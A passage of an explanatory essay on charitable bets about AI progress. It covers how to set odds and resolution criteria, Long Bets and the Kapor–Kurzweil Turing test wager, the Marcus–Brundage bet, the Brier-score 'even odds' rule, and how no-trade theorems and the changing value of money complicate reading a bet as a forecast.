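# Donation Bets on AI Progress: Setting the Terms, Settling the Result and Testing Calibration

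## What a donation bet on AI progress is

A donation bet is a bet in which some or all of the money at stake goes to a charity that one of the parties chooses. The two sides choose a claim about the future, a date and a way to check the claim, and the outcome determines who gives money, how much, and to whom. People who disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will progress have made such bets since 2002, often in public and under their own names.

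### One bet, worked through

Suppose Ana expects a novel by an AI system to reach the *New York Times* list of best-selling hardcover fiction soon, and Ben doubts it. They settle on a claim: by 31 December 2028, the list will include a novel whose publisher states in the book that an AI system wrote the whole text. Ana gives this a 40% chance and Ben gives it 10%.

Their claim is the *resolution criterion*, the written test, with its source and date, that decides who has won. The clause about the publisher covers cases such as a best-seller in January 2029 that a novelist had drafted with a chatbot and then rewritten. Without it, Ana and Ben would have no agreed way to decide whether the book counted.

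Ben first proposes that they each put up $100. A party's *stake* is what it gives up if it loses, and the *odds* are the ratio of the two stakes, so Ben is offering even odds, or 1:1. Ana thinks she has a 40% chance of winning $100 and a 60% chance of losing $100, so she expects to lose $20 on average. She therefore makes a *counter-offer*, a reply that changes a proposed bet's odds, threshold, date, stakes or criterion. She will still stake $100, but she wants Ben to stake $400, which makes the odds 4:1. Now she expects to gain 0.4 × $400 − 0.6 × $100 = $100. Ben thinks he has a 90% chance of winning, so he expects to gain 0.9 × $100 − 0.1 × $400 = $50, and he accepts.

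The *break-even probability* is the probability of the event at which a party expects neither to gain nor to lose. If the person betting on the event stakes *a* and the person betting against it stakes *b*, the break-even probability *p* satisfies *p* × *b* = (1 − *p*) × *a*, so *p* = *a* / (*a* + *b*). For Ana and Ben that is 100/500, or 20%. Even odds always give 50%, so Ana would have expected to lose on Ben's first offer. Both would expect to gain at any break-even probability between Ben's 10% and Ana's 40%, so they could have agreed on any odds between 9:1 and 3:2. These calculations treat a dollar for a party's chosen charity as equal to a dollar in that party's pocket, which many people would dispute.

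*Calibration* is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If Ben gives 10% to each of forty milestones, about four should happen. If twelve happen, the events he rated at 10% have occurred 30% of the time. His single bet with Ana can't show whether he is well calibrated, because even a well-calibrated forecaster sees about one in ten of his 10% events happen.

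### Where the charity comes in

The bet can involve charity in four ways. In the examples that follow, Ana's charity fights malaria, Ben's is a food bank, and the odds are still 4:1.

| Form of the bet | An AI novel makes the list | No AI novel makes the list |
|---|---|---|
| The loser gives to the winner's charity | Ben gives $400 to the malaria charity | Ana gives $100 to the food bank |
| Both gifts go ahead and the winner directs them | The malaria charity gets all $500 | The food bank gets all $500 |
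| One side gives now and the other repays later | The malaria charity keeps the $400 that Ben gave at the start; Ana owes nothing | The malaria charity still keeps Ben's $400, and Ana gives $500 to the food bank |
| Only one party's winnings go to charity | Ben pays $400 to Ana, who keeps it | Ana gives $100 to the food bank |

The winner pays nothing if only the loser gives, but in a *redirected donation* Ana and Ben both give their money whatever happens, and the bet decides only which charity gets it. Ana's break-even probability is still 20% if she would have given her $100 away anyway and sees no value in the food bank, because a one-in-five chance of directing $500 is then worth as much to her as giving $100 for certain. If she thinks the food bank does some good, losing is less bad for her.

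Giving now and repaying later is the charitable version of a *pay-first bet*. *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026) describes a cash example in which Caplan has paid an opponent $250 and is due $500 plus inflation if the world is still here in 2030. The last form is lopsided because one party would keep its winnings and the other's would go to a cause.

The word "conditional" has two meanings here. A *conditional gift* is a promise, made without an opponent, to give a sum if a stated condition holds on a stated date. For example, Ana could promise the food bank $100 if no AI novel has made the list by the end of 2028. A *called-off bet* has an opponent and is void unless a stated condition holds. For example, Ana and Ben could agree that nobody pays if the newspaper bars AI-written books from its list.

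They would then be betting on a different probability. Suppose Ana sees a 20% chance that such a bar is imposed before any AI novel gets through. Her 40% for the milestone falls entirely within the other 80% of cases, so her probability *given no bar* is 40/80, or 50%. At the same 4:1 odds, her expected gain rises from $100 to 0.4 × $400 − 0.4 × $100 = $120, because she no longer loses her stake in the 20% of cases where a bar is imposed.

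### Long Bets

Friends can run a donation bet by email. In *Long Term Bets*, the blogger jefftk (2019) says he does this when he trusts the other person and the sum is small. His alternatives are a joint investment account and Long Bets, a public website for wagers whose proceeds go to charity.

Stewart Brand, the founder of the online community the Well, and Kevin Kelly, then editor at large of *Wired*, started Long Bets in 2002. In May 2002, *Wired* explained that any sceptic can answer a grandiose claim with "Would you bet on that?", and the site keeps track of the wager until it is settled. Kelly writes in *The Million Dollar Long Bet* that the site is meant to encourage responsibility in prediction, long-term thinking and sharper reasoning in forecasts.

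The Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that promotes long-term thinking, runs the site, and its *The Rules of Long Bets* sets out the procedure. A predictor pays $50 to publish, under a real name, a prediction about something of social or scientific importance at least two years away, and argues why it matters and will prove right. A challenger answers with a counterargument. The bet is on once the predictor accepts the challenger, the two agree on stakes of at least $200 a side and the foundation approves. (The minimum was $1,000 in the site's early days, according to *Wanna Bet?*, a press article from the time.) Both sides pay up front, as tax-deductible donations to the foundation, which invests the money and takes half of the growth. The stakes and the other half of the growth go to the winner's charity, so the result decides where the donations go and neither bettor gets any money back.

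If both bettors are alive at the end and agree on who won, that settles the bet. Otherwise the foundation decides. The Long Now Foundation's *12 long bets and predictions about 02020* (2020) reviews the bets then falling due. In one, made in 2002 for stakes of $2,000, the science writer John Horgan bet the physicist Michio Kaku that by 2020 nobody would have won a Nobel Prize for a unified theory of the forces of nature. Horgan won because no such prize had been awarded. In the site's best-known wager, Warren Buffett bet that an index fund would do as well as hedge funds over ten years. Business Insider reports that the proceeds went to Girls Inc. of Omaha, an organisation for underserved girls in his home town.

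Two of the rules limit who can sensibly use the site. Odds are always even, with no partial wins. The foundation writes, "Odds-making is for gamblers, not the game here", and argues that a plain win or loss forces bettors to word their terms clearly. That may be true, but Ana and Ben could not bet there, because both put the AI novel below 50% and would want the same side at even odds. Gwern, in *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity*, also criticises the even odds, as well as the cautious investment of the stakes, which he guesses returns at most 3% a year.

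The foundation's share of the growth further increases how confident a bettor needs to be. jefftk (2019), in *Long Bets by Confidence Level*, asks how sure a bettor must be before a Long Bet sends more to the chosen charity than putting the same money directly into a donor-advised fund, an account that invests gifts until the donor names a recipient. If each side stakes $1,000 and investments double over the term, the $2,000 pot grows by $2,000, the foundation takes $1,000 of that, and the winner's charity gets $3,000. In a donor-advised fund, the bettor's own $1,000 would have grown to $2,000. The bettor therefore needs a two-in-three chance of winning rather than one in two, and about 70% if the foundation takes half of the growth every year over a ten-year term.

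The programmer who wrote the site's original software objected to this way of counting in a comment under *Long Bets by Confidence Level*. He argued that people who make a Long Bet want a clear, visible test of contrasting views, and that no donor-advised fund will keep the record or judge the result. His point about motives is fair, and it means that a bettor's willingness to sign is weaker evidence of confidence than the stakes alone would suggest.

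### Kapor against Kurzweil

The first wager on the site, *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), is on the claim "By 2029 no computer - or 'machine intelligence' - will have passed the Turing Test." In that test, which the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge converses by text with a human and a machine, and the machine passes if judges cannot reliably tell which is which. Mitchell Kapor, who founded the software company Lotus Development, bet that the claim is true, and the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil bet that it is false. The stakes total $20,000, which will go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

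Turing had not specified how long the conversations should last or how expert the judges should be. The two men filled the gap with several pages of rules, which KurzweilAI's *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) carried that April. A committee of three, with one member for each side and one in the middle, picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews each foil and the computer for two hours apiece, which comes to 24 hours of interviews in a trial, and a session has at least three trials. The computer must then meet two conditions:

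- at least two of the three judges take it for a human;
- when the judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, its median rank equals or beats that of at least two of the three foils.

A machine could convince every judge that it is human and still fail, if every judge found it the least convincing of the four candidates. The rules don't specify how many of the trials it has to pass.

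Both men also had to publish their reasons. Kapor argued that human knowledge is largely tacit, comes from having a body and a life, and does not appear in books, so a machine trained on text could not fool a clever judge. Kurzweil relied on the exponential growth of computing power and the reverse engineering of the brain. The systems that now come closest to passing are language models, which owe far more to text than to brain scans, so Kurzweil may well win through a method close to the one Kapor thought hopeless.

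The wager runs to the end of 2029, but as early as 2014 some people claimed that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed. Kurzweil stood to gain from agreeing, but *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) records that he judged that the program fell short. *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) provided stronger evidence. Interrogators chatted with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then chose the one they thought was human. They chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 73% of the time when it was instructed to play a shy young person who used slang, and 36% of the time when it was given no persona. In September 2026 *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reported a pass in Finnish, a setting that its researchers had expected to be harder for the model. In 36 games, judges ended up right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times.

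A stricter experiment got the opposite result. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) followed Turing's own instructions as closely as possible, found that only one participant mistook the model for a human, and called the claims of a pass premature. However, it tested GPT-4, an older model, so the difference may be due to the model as much as to the rules.

None of these experiments followed the wager's rules. Jones and Bergen's median game lasted 4.2 minutes and eight messages, whereas a session under the wager lasts two hours. Their interrogators were undergraduates and paid online participants. The few who said something bizarre or tried a known trick for derailing chatbots were right most often, and a committee would presumably look for judges who know these tactics.

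Kurzweil has not claimed the money. In March 2025, in TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 810 transcript* (2025), he called the Turing test "not very well defined". He predicted that for about five years some people would say an AI had passed and others would not believe them, and that everyone would be convinced by 2029. Barnett's (2020) question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, is based on this bet, and by 30 October 2025 the 525 people who had answered gave Kurzweil's side an 85% chance of winning. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from the Cambridge research centre CHIA, notes that the field largely abandoned the test as a formal benchmark years ago.

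### Three questions for the evidence

A bet needs terms that both sides accept. Kapor and Kurzweil agreed on theirs, but many would-be bettors never do. An offer that no one accepts records only one side's forecast. In 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet on artificial general intelligence. Other experts raised the pool to $500,000 and Kelly offered to host it beside the Kapor–Kurzweil bet, but Musk did not reply (Marcus and Wadhwa, 2022).

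Some results are easier to observe than others. Horgan and Kaku needed only to check the Nobel Prize announcements. Kapor and Kurzweil need a committee, judges, human foils and at least 72 hours of interviews, all of which somebody has to organise before 2030.

The result of a bet at even odds reveals little about the forecasters. Accepting the bet shows only which side of 50% a person is on, and only roughly, because the foundation takes a share of the growth. Kurzweil could have accepted the same terms in 2002 whether he was 70% or 99% sure, and a win would look the same in either case.

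## Odds and charitable stakes that both sides can accept

### When both sides expect to gain

Ana and Ben could agree to bet on the AI novel because the break-even probability of 20% lay between his 10% and her 40%. Rearranging the sums from that example shows how much each side of any bet expects to gain. The person betting on the event stakes *a* and gives the event probability *P*, while the opponent stakes *b* and gives it probability *Q*. As before, the break-even probability *p* is *a* / (*a* + *b*).

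- The person betting on the event expects *P* × *b* − (1 − *P*) × *a*, which equals (*a* + *b*) × (*P* − *p*).
- The opponent expects (1 − *Q*) × *a* − *Q* × *b*, which equals (*a* + *b*) × (*p* − *Q*).

Each side's expected gain is therefore the pot multiplied by the difference between its probability and the break-even probability. Ana's expected gain is $500 × (0.40 − 0.20) = $100, and Ben's is $500 × (0.20 − 0.10) = $50. Both gains are positive only when the break-even probability lies between Ana's and Ben's, so if they held the same probability, no odds would give both a positive expected gain.

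The two expected gains add up to (*a* + *b*) × (*P* − *Q*), which doesn't depend on the odds. With a $500 pot and 30 percentage points of disagreement, Ana and Ben expect a combined gain of $150, and the odds only determine how they split it. At 3:1, the break-even probability would be 25% and each would expect to gain $75.

(Philosophers use the same fraction with different words. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*, *a* / (*a* + *b*) is the "betting quotient", and "stake" means the whole pot.)

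The $150 exists only in their forecasts, since whatever one side wins, the other loses. Economists usually count a trade that both parties want as an improvement. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* argues that this reasoning is less compelling when outcomes are uncertain and the parties hold different beliefs. That seems right for Ana and Ben, because their eagerness to bet reflects how much they disagree, and at most one of them is right to be eager. A better defence of their bet is that a charity gets some money and the disagreement goes on record.

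The fact that both sides expect to gain doesn't settle which odds are fair. In a discussion titled *If Alice thinks X happens with a probability of 20%*, where Bob thinks the probability is 40%, the person asking wanted odds that give both the same expected gain. One commenter replied that any break-even probability from 21% to 39% is fair in the sense that both prefer the bet to no bet. The commenter added that the same amount of money may not benefit both equally, because one may need it more.

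### Splitting the gain without rewarding a bluff

The simplest way to give both sides the same expected gain is to set the break-even probability halfway between their estimates. Suppose Ana and Ben also disagree about whether a song written and sung entirely by an AI system will top the Billboard Hot 100 by the end of 2028. Ana says 70%, Ben says 40%, and neither will stake more than $330. The halfway point is 55%, so Ana stakes $330 against Ben's $270, and each expects to gain $90.

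Ana can raise her expected gain by lying. If Ben states his 40% first and she then claims to believe 50%, the break-even probability falls to 45%. She now stakes $270 against his $330, and at her real probability of 70% she expects to gain 0.7 × $330 − 0.3 × $270 = $150. Ben still expects to gain $30, so he has no obvious reason to refuse. *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* (2025) gives an example of the same trick in a bet on whether it will rain tomorrow. A man who believes the probability is 80% claims 65% against an opponent's 60%, which raises his expected gain from about $1.43 to $2.80.

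Garrabrant (2014), in *Even Odds*, gives a rule that removes the temptation by letting the size of the bet depend on the stated probabilities as well. It rests on the *Brier score*, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. The two sides agree on a scale, which is the most that either could ever lose, and the one with the worse score pays the difference between the scores multiplied by that scale. With a scale of $1,000, the song bet looks like this:

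| Outcome | Ana's score (she said 70%) | Ben's score (he said 40%) | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI song tops the chart | 0.3² = 0.09 | 0.6² = 0.36 | Ben pays $270 |
| No AI song tops the chart | 0.7² = 0.49 | 0.4² = 0.16 | Ana pays $330 |

Ana risks $330 to win $270, so she breaks even at a probability of 330/600, or 55%, which is halfway between her probability and Ben's. She expects to gain 0.7 × $270 − 0.3 × $330 = $90, and Ben expects to gain 0.6 × $330 − 0.4 × $270 = $90. The halfway rule gives the same terms when both report honestly, but now Ana has no reason to misstate her probability.

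To see why, notice that nothing Ana says changes Ben's score. She can only help herself by lowering the score she expects to get. If she believes *P* and states *r*, her expected Brier score is

*P* × (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *P*) × *r*² = *P* × (1 − *P*) + (*r* − *P*)².

The first term on the right is the uncertainty she is stuck with, and the second is zero only when she states what she believes. On a scale of $1,000, a misstatement of 20 points costs her $1,000 × 0.2² = $40 in expectation, whichever way she shades:

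| Ana states | She wins | She loses | Break-even | Her expected gain at a true 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $110 | $90 | 45% | $50 |
| 70% | $270 | $330 | 55% | $90 |
| 90% | $350 | $650 | 65% | $50 |

If she claims 50%, she gets better odds, as she did under the halfway rule, but the pot shrinks from $600 to $200 and she loses more from the smaller pot than she gains from the better odds. If she claims 90%, the pot is bigger but the odds are too poor. The same algebra applies to Ben. It holds whatever the other side states, so neither has to guess whether the other is bluffing.

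Garrabrant derived the stakes from two requirements, that both sides expect the same profit and that neither can profit by lying. He wrote the second as a differential equation and solved it. In his example, one person is 99% sure of a claim and the other gives it 67%. On a scale of $25, the first puts up $13.28 and the second $2.72. A reader of *Even Odds* then pointed out that the solution amounts to an exchange of Brier scores, and summed it up as "Each puts in the square of their surprise, then swap." Another reader extended the idea to groups, where each person receives or pays the difference between their own score and the average of everyone else's.

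In practice, the rule produces small bets. Each side's expected gain is the scale times the square of the disagreement, so two people who are ten percentage points apart on a $1,000 scale each expect to gain only $10. One reader who ran the rule in a betting thread reported that two prominent users stopped using it because their bets were much smaller than they had expected. *Cheating at Bets with the Even Odds Algorithm* suggests setting the scale at about four times the amount one would normally like to win or lose.

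Scaling the bet up afterwards to fix the problem makes bluffing worthwhile again. If Ana claims 50%, she stands to win only $110 or lose $90. If she can then triple both figures, she stands to win $330 or lose $270, the same terms she got by lying under the halfway rule. Garrabrant conceded to a commenter, Wei Dai, that the rule guarantees honesty only when the maximum is fixed. Wei Dai then pointed out that the two bettors still have money left and could make a second bet with it, and that anyone who foresees the second bet has a reason to distort the probability they give in the first. Ana and Ben should therefore agree on the scale before either names a probability, using the smaller limit if their limits differ, and should not change the sums once the rule has produced them.

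### What Marcus and Brundage put at risk

The reasoning so far treats the stakes as money won and lost. A charitable stake is harder to value, and a bet from the end of 2024 shows why. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage bet on whether AI systems will be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by that date, as judged by a panel. Marcus is the sceptic who offered Musk a bet in 2022. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier, expects fast progress. If AI can do eight or more of the tasks, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses; otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses.

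Brundage is risking $20,000 to win $2,000, so his break-even probability is 20,000/22,000, or 90.9%. Taken at face value, the two men's acceptance of the bet shows that Brundage thought AI was more than 90.9% likely to manage the eight tasks and that Marcus thought it less likely than that. The 10:1 odds don't show how far below 90.9% Marcus's estimate was, or that he needed odds that long to accept. If he gave AI an 85% chance, he would have expected to gain 0.15 × $20,000 − 0.85 × $2,000 = $1,300, and if he gave it 10%, he would have expected to gain $17,800, so he would have accepted in either case. The two men later added a note advising readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds.

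Other forecasters thought Marcus had by far the better side of the bet. In January 2025, the 54 people who had answered Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17% chance. At that probability, Brundage would lose $16,260 on average. The bet is still running. In 2026, a thread called *On Progress Toward AGI* quoted Marcus as writing that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of the ten tasks. Marcus is not a neutral observer, however, and the panel does not have to decide until after the end of 2027.

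The two men also pledged to donate their stakes whoever wins. If Brundage wins, he still donates his $20,000, but to a charity he picks. The bet is therefore a redirected donation, in which charities receive $22,000 either way and the winner chooses where all of it goes. The men say they made the pledge because the bet is meant to contribute to public discussion, not to make money for anyone.

How much the pledge changes what each man stands to lose depends on what he would have done without the bet. Suppose first that each would have given the sum he staked to his own charity anyway, and that neither sees any value in the other's charity. If Brundage wins, his charity gets $22,000 instead of $20,000, so he is $2,000 ahead. If he loses, it gets nothing and he is $20,000 behind, so the odds really are 10:1.

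Now suppose that he would otherwise have kept the $20,000, and that he values a dollar given to his charity as much as 50 cents kept. If he wins, the charity gets $22,000, which is worth $11,000 to him, but he has paid $20,000, so he is $9,000 worse off. If he loses, he is $20,000 worse off. The bet is therefore not worth accepting for the money alone, whatever his probability of winning. The odds are 10:1 for him only if he would have given the $20,000 anyway or values a dollar given as much as a dollar kept, and someone who values them equally would presumably be giving already.

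Losing also costs less if the other side's charity does some good, as Ana might think of the food bank. Suppose Brundage values a dollar to Marcus's charity at 80 cents to his own. When he loses, his $20,000 still does $16,000 worth of good by his lights, so redirecting it costs him only $4,000. What he gains by winning shrinks too, but only if Marcus's $2,000 was going to charity anyway:

| Without the bet | Value to Brundage of $1 to Marcus's charity | If Brundage wins | If Brundage loses | Break-even |
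|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each man gives the same sum to his own charity | nothing | +$2,000 | −$20,000 | 90.9% |
| Each man gives the same sum to his own charity | 80 cents | +$400 | −$4,000 | 90.9% |
| Brundage gives his $20,000 and Marcus gives nothing | 80 cents | +$2,000 | −$2,400 | 54.5% |

When the same sums go to charity either way, the odds stay at 10:1 and the bet is a fifth of its apparent size. The last row is more damaging, because there the bet draws a new $2,000 into charity and Brundage values Marcus's charity at 80 cents on the dollar. If he loses, all $22,000 goes to that charity. This is worth $17,600 to him, only $2,400 less than the $20,000 he would have given anyway. He could sensibly accept the bet if he thought he had a 60% chance of winning. If he valued Marcus's charity at more than 90.9 cents on the dollar, he would come out ahead even if he lost.

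The effect is much stronger for the side with the smaller stake. If Marcus would have given his $2,000 anyway and Brundage would have given nothing, Marcus could accept the bet certain that he would lose and still come out ahead, as long as he values Brundage's charity at more than about 9 cents on the dollar.

These figures are hypothetical, since the published terms do not include what either man would otherwise have given or what he thinks of the other's charity. Reading 90.9% as Brundage's confidence therefore depends on several assumptions about his giving. Ana and Ben could make their own bet easier to interpret by writing down what each would have donated anyway and by choosing charities that the other side doesn't care for much. A charity that the other side thinks harmful would make the stake larger than its face value, but it might also deter that side from betting at all.

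### Bets that are off unless a condition holds

A disagreement about AI progress is often partly a disagreement about something else, such as regulation. Suppose the claim is that an AI system will run a profitable company without human help by the end of 2030. Suppose also that a strict legal limit on computing power for AI training, if imposed before 2029, would make this impossible. Ana thinks such a limit has a 50% chance, while Ben gives it 10%. Both think the milestone has a 60% chance if there is no limit.

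Ana's overall probability is then 0.5 × 60% = 30%, and Ben's is 0.9 × 60% = 54%. They agree about the technology and differ only about lawmakers. But they could easily agree on a bet with a break-even of 42%, and anyone reading it later would think Ben was more optimistic about AI.

A called-off bet separates the two questions, because nobody pays if lawmakers impose the limit. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti used this kind of bet to define conditional probability. Baratgin explains in *Discovering Early de Finetti Writings on Trivalent Theory of Conditionals* that de Finetti treated an "if" statement like the bet, as true when the bet would be won, false when it would be lost, and void when it would be called off. De Finetti presented the theory in a Paris lecture published in 1937.

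In a conditional bet, the break-even probability is still *a* / (*a* + *b*), but it is now the probability of the event *given the condition*. Money changes hands only if the condition holds, so the person betting on the event breaks even when the chance of "condition and event" times *b* equals the chance of "condition and no event" times *a*. Dividing both sides by the chance of the condition gives the formula. Ana and Ben both put the conditional probability at 60%, so they would discover that no odds give both of them an expected gain.

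If Ana and Ben did disagree about the technology, their views on how likely the condition was to hold would still affect how much each expected to gain. Suppose that, given no limit, Ana puts the milestone at 70% and Ben at 40%, and they use the Brier rule with a $1,000 scale. Each would expect to gain $90 if the bet were certain to stand. But Ana thinks it has a 50% chance of standing, so she expects $45, while Ben thinks it has a 90% chance, so he expects $81. Although their expected gains are no longer equal, each still maximizes their own by reporting their true probability.

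The terms of a donation bet of this kind have to cover what happens to pledged gifts if the bet is called off, and the natural answer is that each side's money goes to its own charity. The result is also a forecast only about worlds without a limit, which may differ from what would happen if somebody removed one. Lawmakers might impose a limit because AI was advancing fast, in which case the worlds without a limit would tend to be the ones where progress was slow anyway.

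### A willing opponent as evidence

So far Ana and Ben have kept their probabilities fixed while bargaining, but perhaps they shouldn't. If Ben offers $400 against Ana's $100, she might wonder what he knows, and if she accepts at once, he might wonder what she knows.

The theoretical case for this worry starts with a theorem that Aumann proved in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). It concerns two people who reason perfectly and start with the same prior, meaning the same probabilities before either sees any evidence. They may then see different evidence, but if their resulting probabilities for an event are *common knowledge*, those probabilities must be equal. Common knowledge means that both know them, each knows that the other knows, each knows that the other knows that, and so on without end.

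Milgrom and Stokey (1982), in *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge*, extended the idea to trades and bets. Their example is worth following, because it shows confidence disappearing on both sides. There are five possible clues about whether a claim is true:

| Clue | Chance of this clue | Chance that the claim is true, given the clue |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
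| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

The first bettor learns only whether the clue is "1 or 2", "3 or 4", or "5". The second learns only whether it is "1", "2 or 3", or "4 or 5". Somebody proposes a one-dollar bet at even odds, with the first bettor betting that the claim is true. Suppose the clue is 3. The first bettor knows that the clue is 3 or 4 and calculates a two-thirds chance that the claim is true. The second knows that the clue is 2 or 3 and calculates a two-thirds chance that the claim is false, so both are keen to bet.

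Each bettor then considers what the other's acceptance would reveal. The second bettor would refuse on clue 1, where the claim is probably true. If the first bettor had learned "1 or 2", his acceptance would tell her that the clue was 2, and she would refuse as well. By the same reasoning, the second bettor would refuse on "4 or 5", because the first bettor refuses on 5, so her acceptance would mean that the clue was 4, which is bad for him. He therefore accepts only if he has learned "2 or 3". The first bettor, who knows that the clue is 3 or 4, can now see that if he accepts, it must be 3, where the claim is a coin toss. She can no longer rely on her two-thirds confidence, so she will decline if she dislikes risk even slightly, and so will he.

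The general result is that new private information gives such people no reason to trade. Another economist called it the Groucho Marx theorem, after the joke about not wanting to join a club that would accept him. Morris, in *Trade and Information*, sets out its conditions:

- nobody involved likes risk for its own sake;
- before the new information arrives, the parties have already made every trade that would benefit them all;
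- they agree on how to interpret evidence, even if they started with different views;
- it is common knowledge that each of them finds the proposed trade acceptable.

Bets about AI break several of these conditions, most importantly the one about earlier trades. Milgrom and Stokey allow people to start with different probabilities, but assume they have already bet on those differences as much as they want to. Under that assumption, the theorem rules out further bets prompted by private news. Two people who have never bet on AI don't meet the assumption, so the theorem doesn't rule out a first bet between them.

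People also disagree about what the evidence means. Kapor and Kurzweil published their reasons and still wanted opposite sides of their bet, because each had read the other's argument and thought it weak. Neither was relying on private information. In much of the debate about AI progress, both sides have likewise seen the same public results but interpret them differently. An opponent's offer to bet is then weak evidence of private information, though it is still evidence that a thoughtful person disagrees.

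Some bettors want more from a bet than an expected profit. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* describes a bet that one side, Remmelt, treats as a hedge. If the market crashes, he intends to use his winnings to organise communities against the weakened AI companies. His opponent, an experienced trader, hopes to profit and will probably donate what he wins. Both can be acting sensibly even if neither has better information, because Remmelt has a particular use for the money in a crash. Similarly, Marcus and Brundage want to contribute to public discussion. If each man values a clear public test, both can gain from the bet itself.

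Doubting that real people reason through endless layers of "she knows that he knows" is a less promising way around the no-trade result. Milgrom and Stokey show that less sophisticated bettors would accept the bet on clue 3, but *Learning and Belief Based Trade* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2005) uses the theory of learning in games to show that no-trade results do not need common knowledge of the gains. Learning takes practice, though, and somebody who makes one ten-year bet on AI gets very little.

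These replies do not fully answer the objection. It is strongest when one side may have private information, as an employee of an AI company might about an unreleased model, or when one side sets the claim, date and odds and then offers the bet to anyone. The person who accepts an open offer is likely to be the one most confident that the offer is a mistake.

A reader of *Even Odds* who had learned to trade at a finance internship described a partial defence: quoting two prices. Ben could offer to pay 40 cents for a contract that pays $1 if the event happens, or to sell the same contract for 60 cents, and let Ana choose. If he thinks the probability is 50%, he has a 10-cent margin on either side to cover the chance that she knows something he doesn't. But he gives up any bet with an opponent whose probability is between 40% and 60%.

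Ben can also allow for Ana's knowledge by revising his own probability before he answers. In the bet on the AI novel, he began at 10%, and her counter-offer broke even at 20%. If her eagerness raises his estimate to 15%, his expected gain falls from $50 to $25 and he should still accept. If it raises his estimate above 20%, he should decline. His answer therefore reflects what he believes after hearing from Ana, which may differ from what he believed before.

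## Bets when money would be worth less to the winner

Every calculation so far has treated a dollar won as worth the same as a dollar lost. That works well enough for bets on an AI novel or song, which would barely change what money can buy. It can fail badly for bets on the most dramatic claims about AI, because the bettor may expect to be dead, very rich or too late to influence anything by the time the winnings arrive.

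### How sure someone must be to accept an even bet

Suppose the claim is that by the end of 2030 AI systems will do every paid job better and more cheaply than people. Ana gives this a 60% chance, Ben gives it 20%, and Ben proposes that they each stake $1,000. Counting only dollars, Ana expects to gain 0.6 × $1,000 − 0.4 × $1,000 = $200. But she also thinks that if the claim came true, her malaria charity would already have so much money that another $1,000 would do only as much good as $100 does otherwise. Her expected gain is then 0.6 × $100 − 0.4 × $1,000, a loss of $340, so she should refuse the bet even though she thinks she would probably win it.

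Let *k* be the worth of a dollar if the event happens, as a fraction of its worth if it doesn't. In an even bet, Ana breaks even when *P* × *k* = 1 − *P*, so she needs a probability above 1 / (1 + *k*):

| Worth of a dollar after the event (*k*) | Probability needed to accept an even bet |
|---|---|
| $1.00 | 50% |
| 50 cents | 67% |
| 10 cents | 91% |
| 1 cent | 99% |

Longer odds sometimes make the bet acceptable to both sides. If Ana stakes *a* and Ben stakes *b*, her break-even probability becomes *a* / (*a* + *k* × *b*). If she gives the event a 60% chance and *k* is 0.1, she needs Ben to stake at least $6.67 for each dollar of hers. Ben expects money to keep its value, so if he gives the event a 20% chance, he will stake at most $4. They can't agree on any odds, even though their probabilities are 40 percentage points apart. If Ben gave the event only a 5% chance, he would stake up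 to $19, and they could settle on 10:1.

Anyone who read about that 10:1 bet would probably underestimate how likely Ana thinks the event is. The ordinary formula puts her break-even probability at 1/11, or 9%, but the true figure is 50%. The odds Ben would offer also depend on how he values money. If he agreed with her that a dollar would be worth only ten cents after the event, he would lose little by paying her, and he would offer up to $40 for each of her dollars even if he gave the event a 20% chance.

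The Brier rule no longer rewards honesty either. Ana's own score still determines what she gains or loses, but that score now matters ten times as much to her if the event doesn't happen as if it does. If she believes the probability *P* is 60%, she does best by stating *P* × *k* / (*P* × *k* + 1 − *P*), which is 0.06/0.46, or 13%.

Kadane and Winkler published the general result in 1988, and *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities* (Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, 1999) reprints it. They examined lotteries, scoring rules and promissory notes as ways of paying an expert to state a probability. With all three, the expert states her real probability if an extra dollar is always worth the same to her. If its worth depends on how rich she is, and the event would also affect her fortune in other ways, the probability she states can differ from her real one under all three. Making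 the payments very small removes the distortion from scoring rules and promissory notes only if she has no other stake in the event. Ana therefore can't fix her problem by betting $10 instead of $1,000.

Home insurance is a case where money is worth more after the event. A homeowner who insures against fire is in effect betting on a fire at poor odds, but nobody concludes that she expects one. Similarly, Ana might bet that governments will sign a treaty to slow AI. If she thinks a dollar would do twice as much good under such a treaty, a bet at even odds is worth taking whenever she puts the chance of a treaty above one in three, so accepting it could make her seem more confident of a treaty than she is.

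### Grilo's offer on superintelligence

An open offer made in January 2025 faced this difficulty. In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told*, Grilo (2025) offered to bet $10,000 at even odds against superintelligent AI by the end of 2028. If a Metaculus question about superintelligence resolves without ambiguity by then, he pays $10,000 the month after it resolves. If it doesn't, the other side pays him $10,000 in January 2029, and he plans to give his profit to animal welfare organisations. Both sums are adjusted for inflation using the US consumer price index.

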